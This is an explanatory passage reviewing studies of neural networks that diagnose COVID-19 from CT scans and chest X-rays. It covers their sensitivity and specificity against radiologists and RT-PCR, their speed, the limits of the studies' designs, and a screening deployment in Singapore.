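In the test sets that Kriza and colleagues reviewed, the median sensitivity was 71.1% for human readers, 85% for models and 91.3% for readers who could see a model's answer. The median specificities were 85%, 86.5% and 91.1%. The medians for the three groups come from different studies with different patients, so the differences between them don't measure how much a given doctor would gain from a model. All three studies of assisted readers used CT scans. In one, by Bai and colleagues, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 79% to 88% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 95%. But that study excluded infected patients whose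 scans looked normal, whom any reader of scans would miss.

Neural networks may also help radiologists read chest X-rays. In *Computer-aided diagnosis of chest X-ray for COVID-19 diagnosis in external validation study*, eight radiologists sorted X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. Their average accuracy was 69.6% without the network's help, compared with 73.3% for the network alone. The radiologists' AUC for COVID-19 improved significantly when they saw the network's output.

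Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 are infected, a first RT-PCR swab test that detects 82% of infections would find 41 and raise almost no false alarms. Ali-M3, with the sensitivity and specificity measured in Japan, would find 40 and also flag about 300 uninfected people. A hospital that had the swab result would learn little from adding the scan, except perhaps about the nine infections that the swab missed. These studies cannot show whether a program finds such missed infections, because they use RT-PCR results as the labels. To find out, a study would have to retest the same patients some days later.

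The programs' advantage was speed. In early 2020 a laboratory result could take days, while DeepCOVID-XR analysed 300 X-rays in 18 minutes, which took each radiologist two and a half to three and a half hours. In another study in the review, Wang and colleagues calculated that an automatic alert would shorten the median time between a CT scan and a decision by a doctor at a fever clinic by between 19 minutes and more than three hours, depending on the hospital, if doctors responded to every alert at once.

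Sun and colleagues argue that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 can still be useful. Doctors use the white blood cell count when they suspect appendicitis, although its AUC is only 0.70 to 0.75, because it adds to what they learn from examining the patient. The comparison holds only if the X-ray tool adds something to a patient's symptoms and history, which the study did not test. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that by 2021 rapid PCR tests had reduced the need for quick diagnosis from X-rays, and they see more use for such tools in places without laboratories.

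Singapore's national COVID-19 screening centre used a network for the more modest task of detecting pneumonia of any kind and moving abnormal X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model Deployed at a National COVID-19* reports that the network performed as well on live patients as it had in simulated use, and that radiologists' reports came back sooner. The network only had to find pneumonia visible on an X-ray, and the centre still used swabs to diagnose COVID-19.
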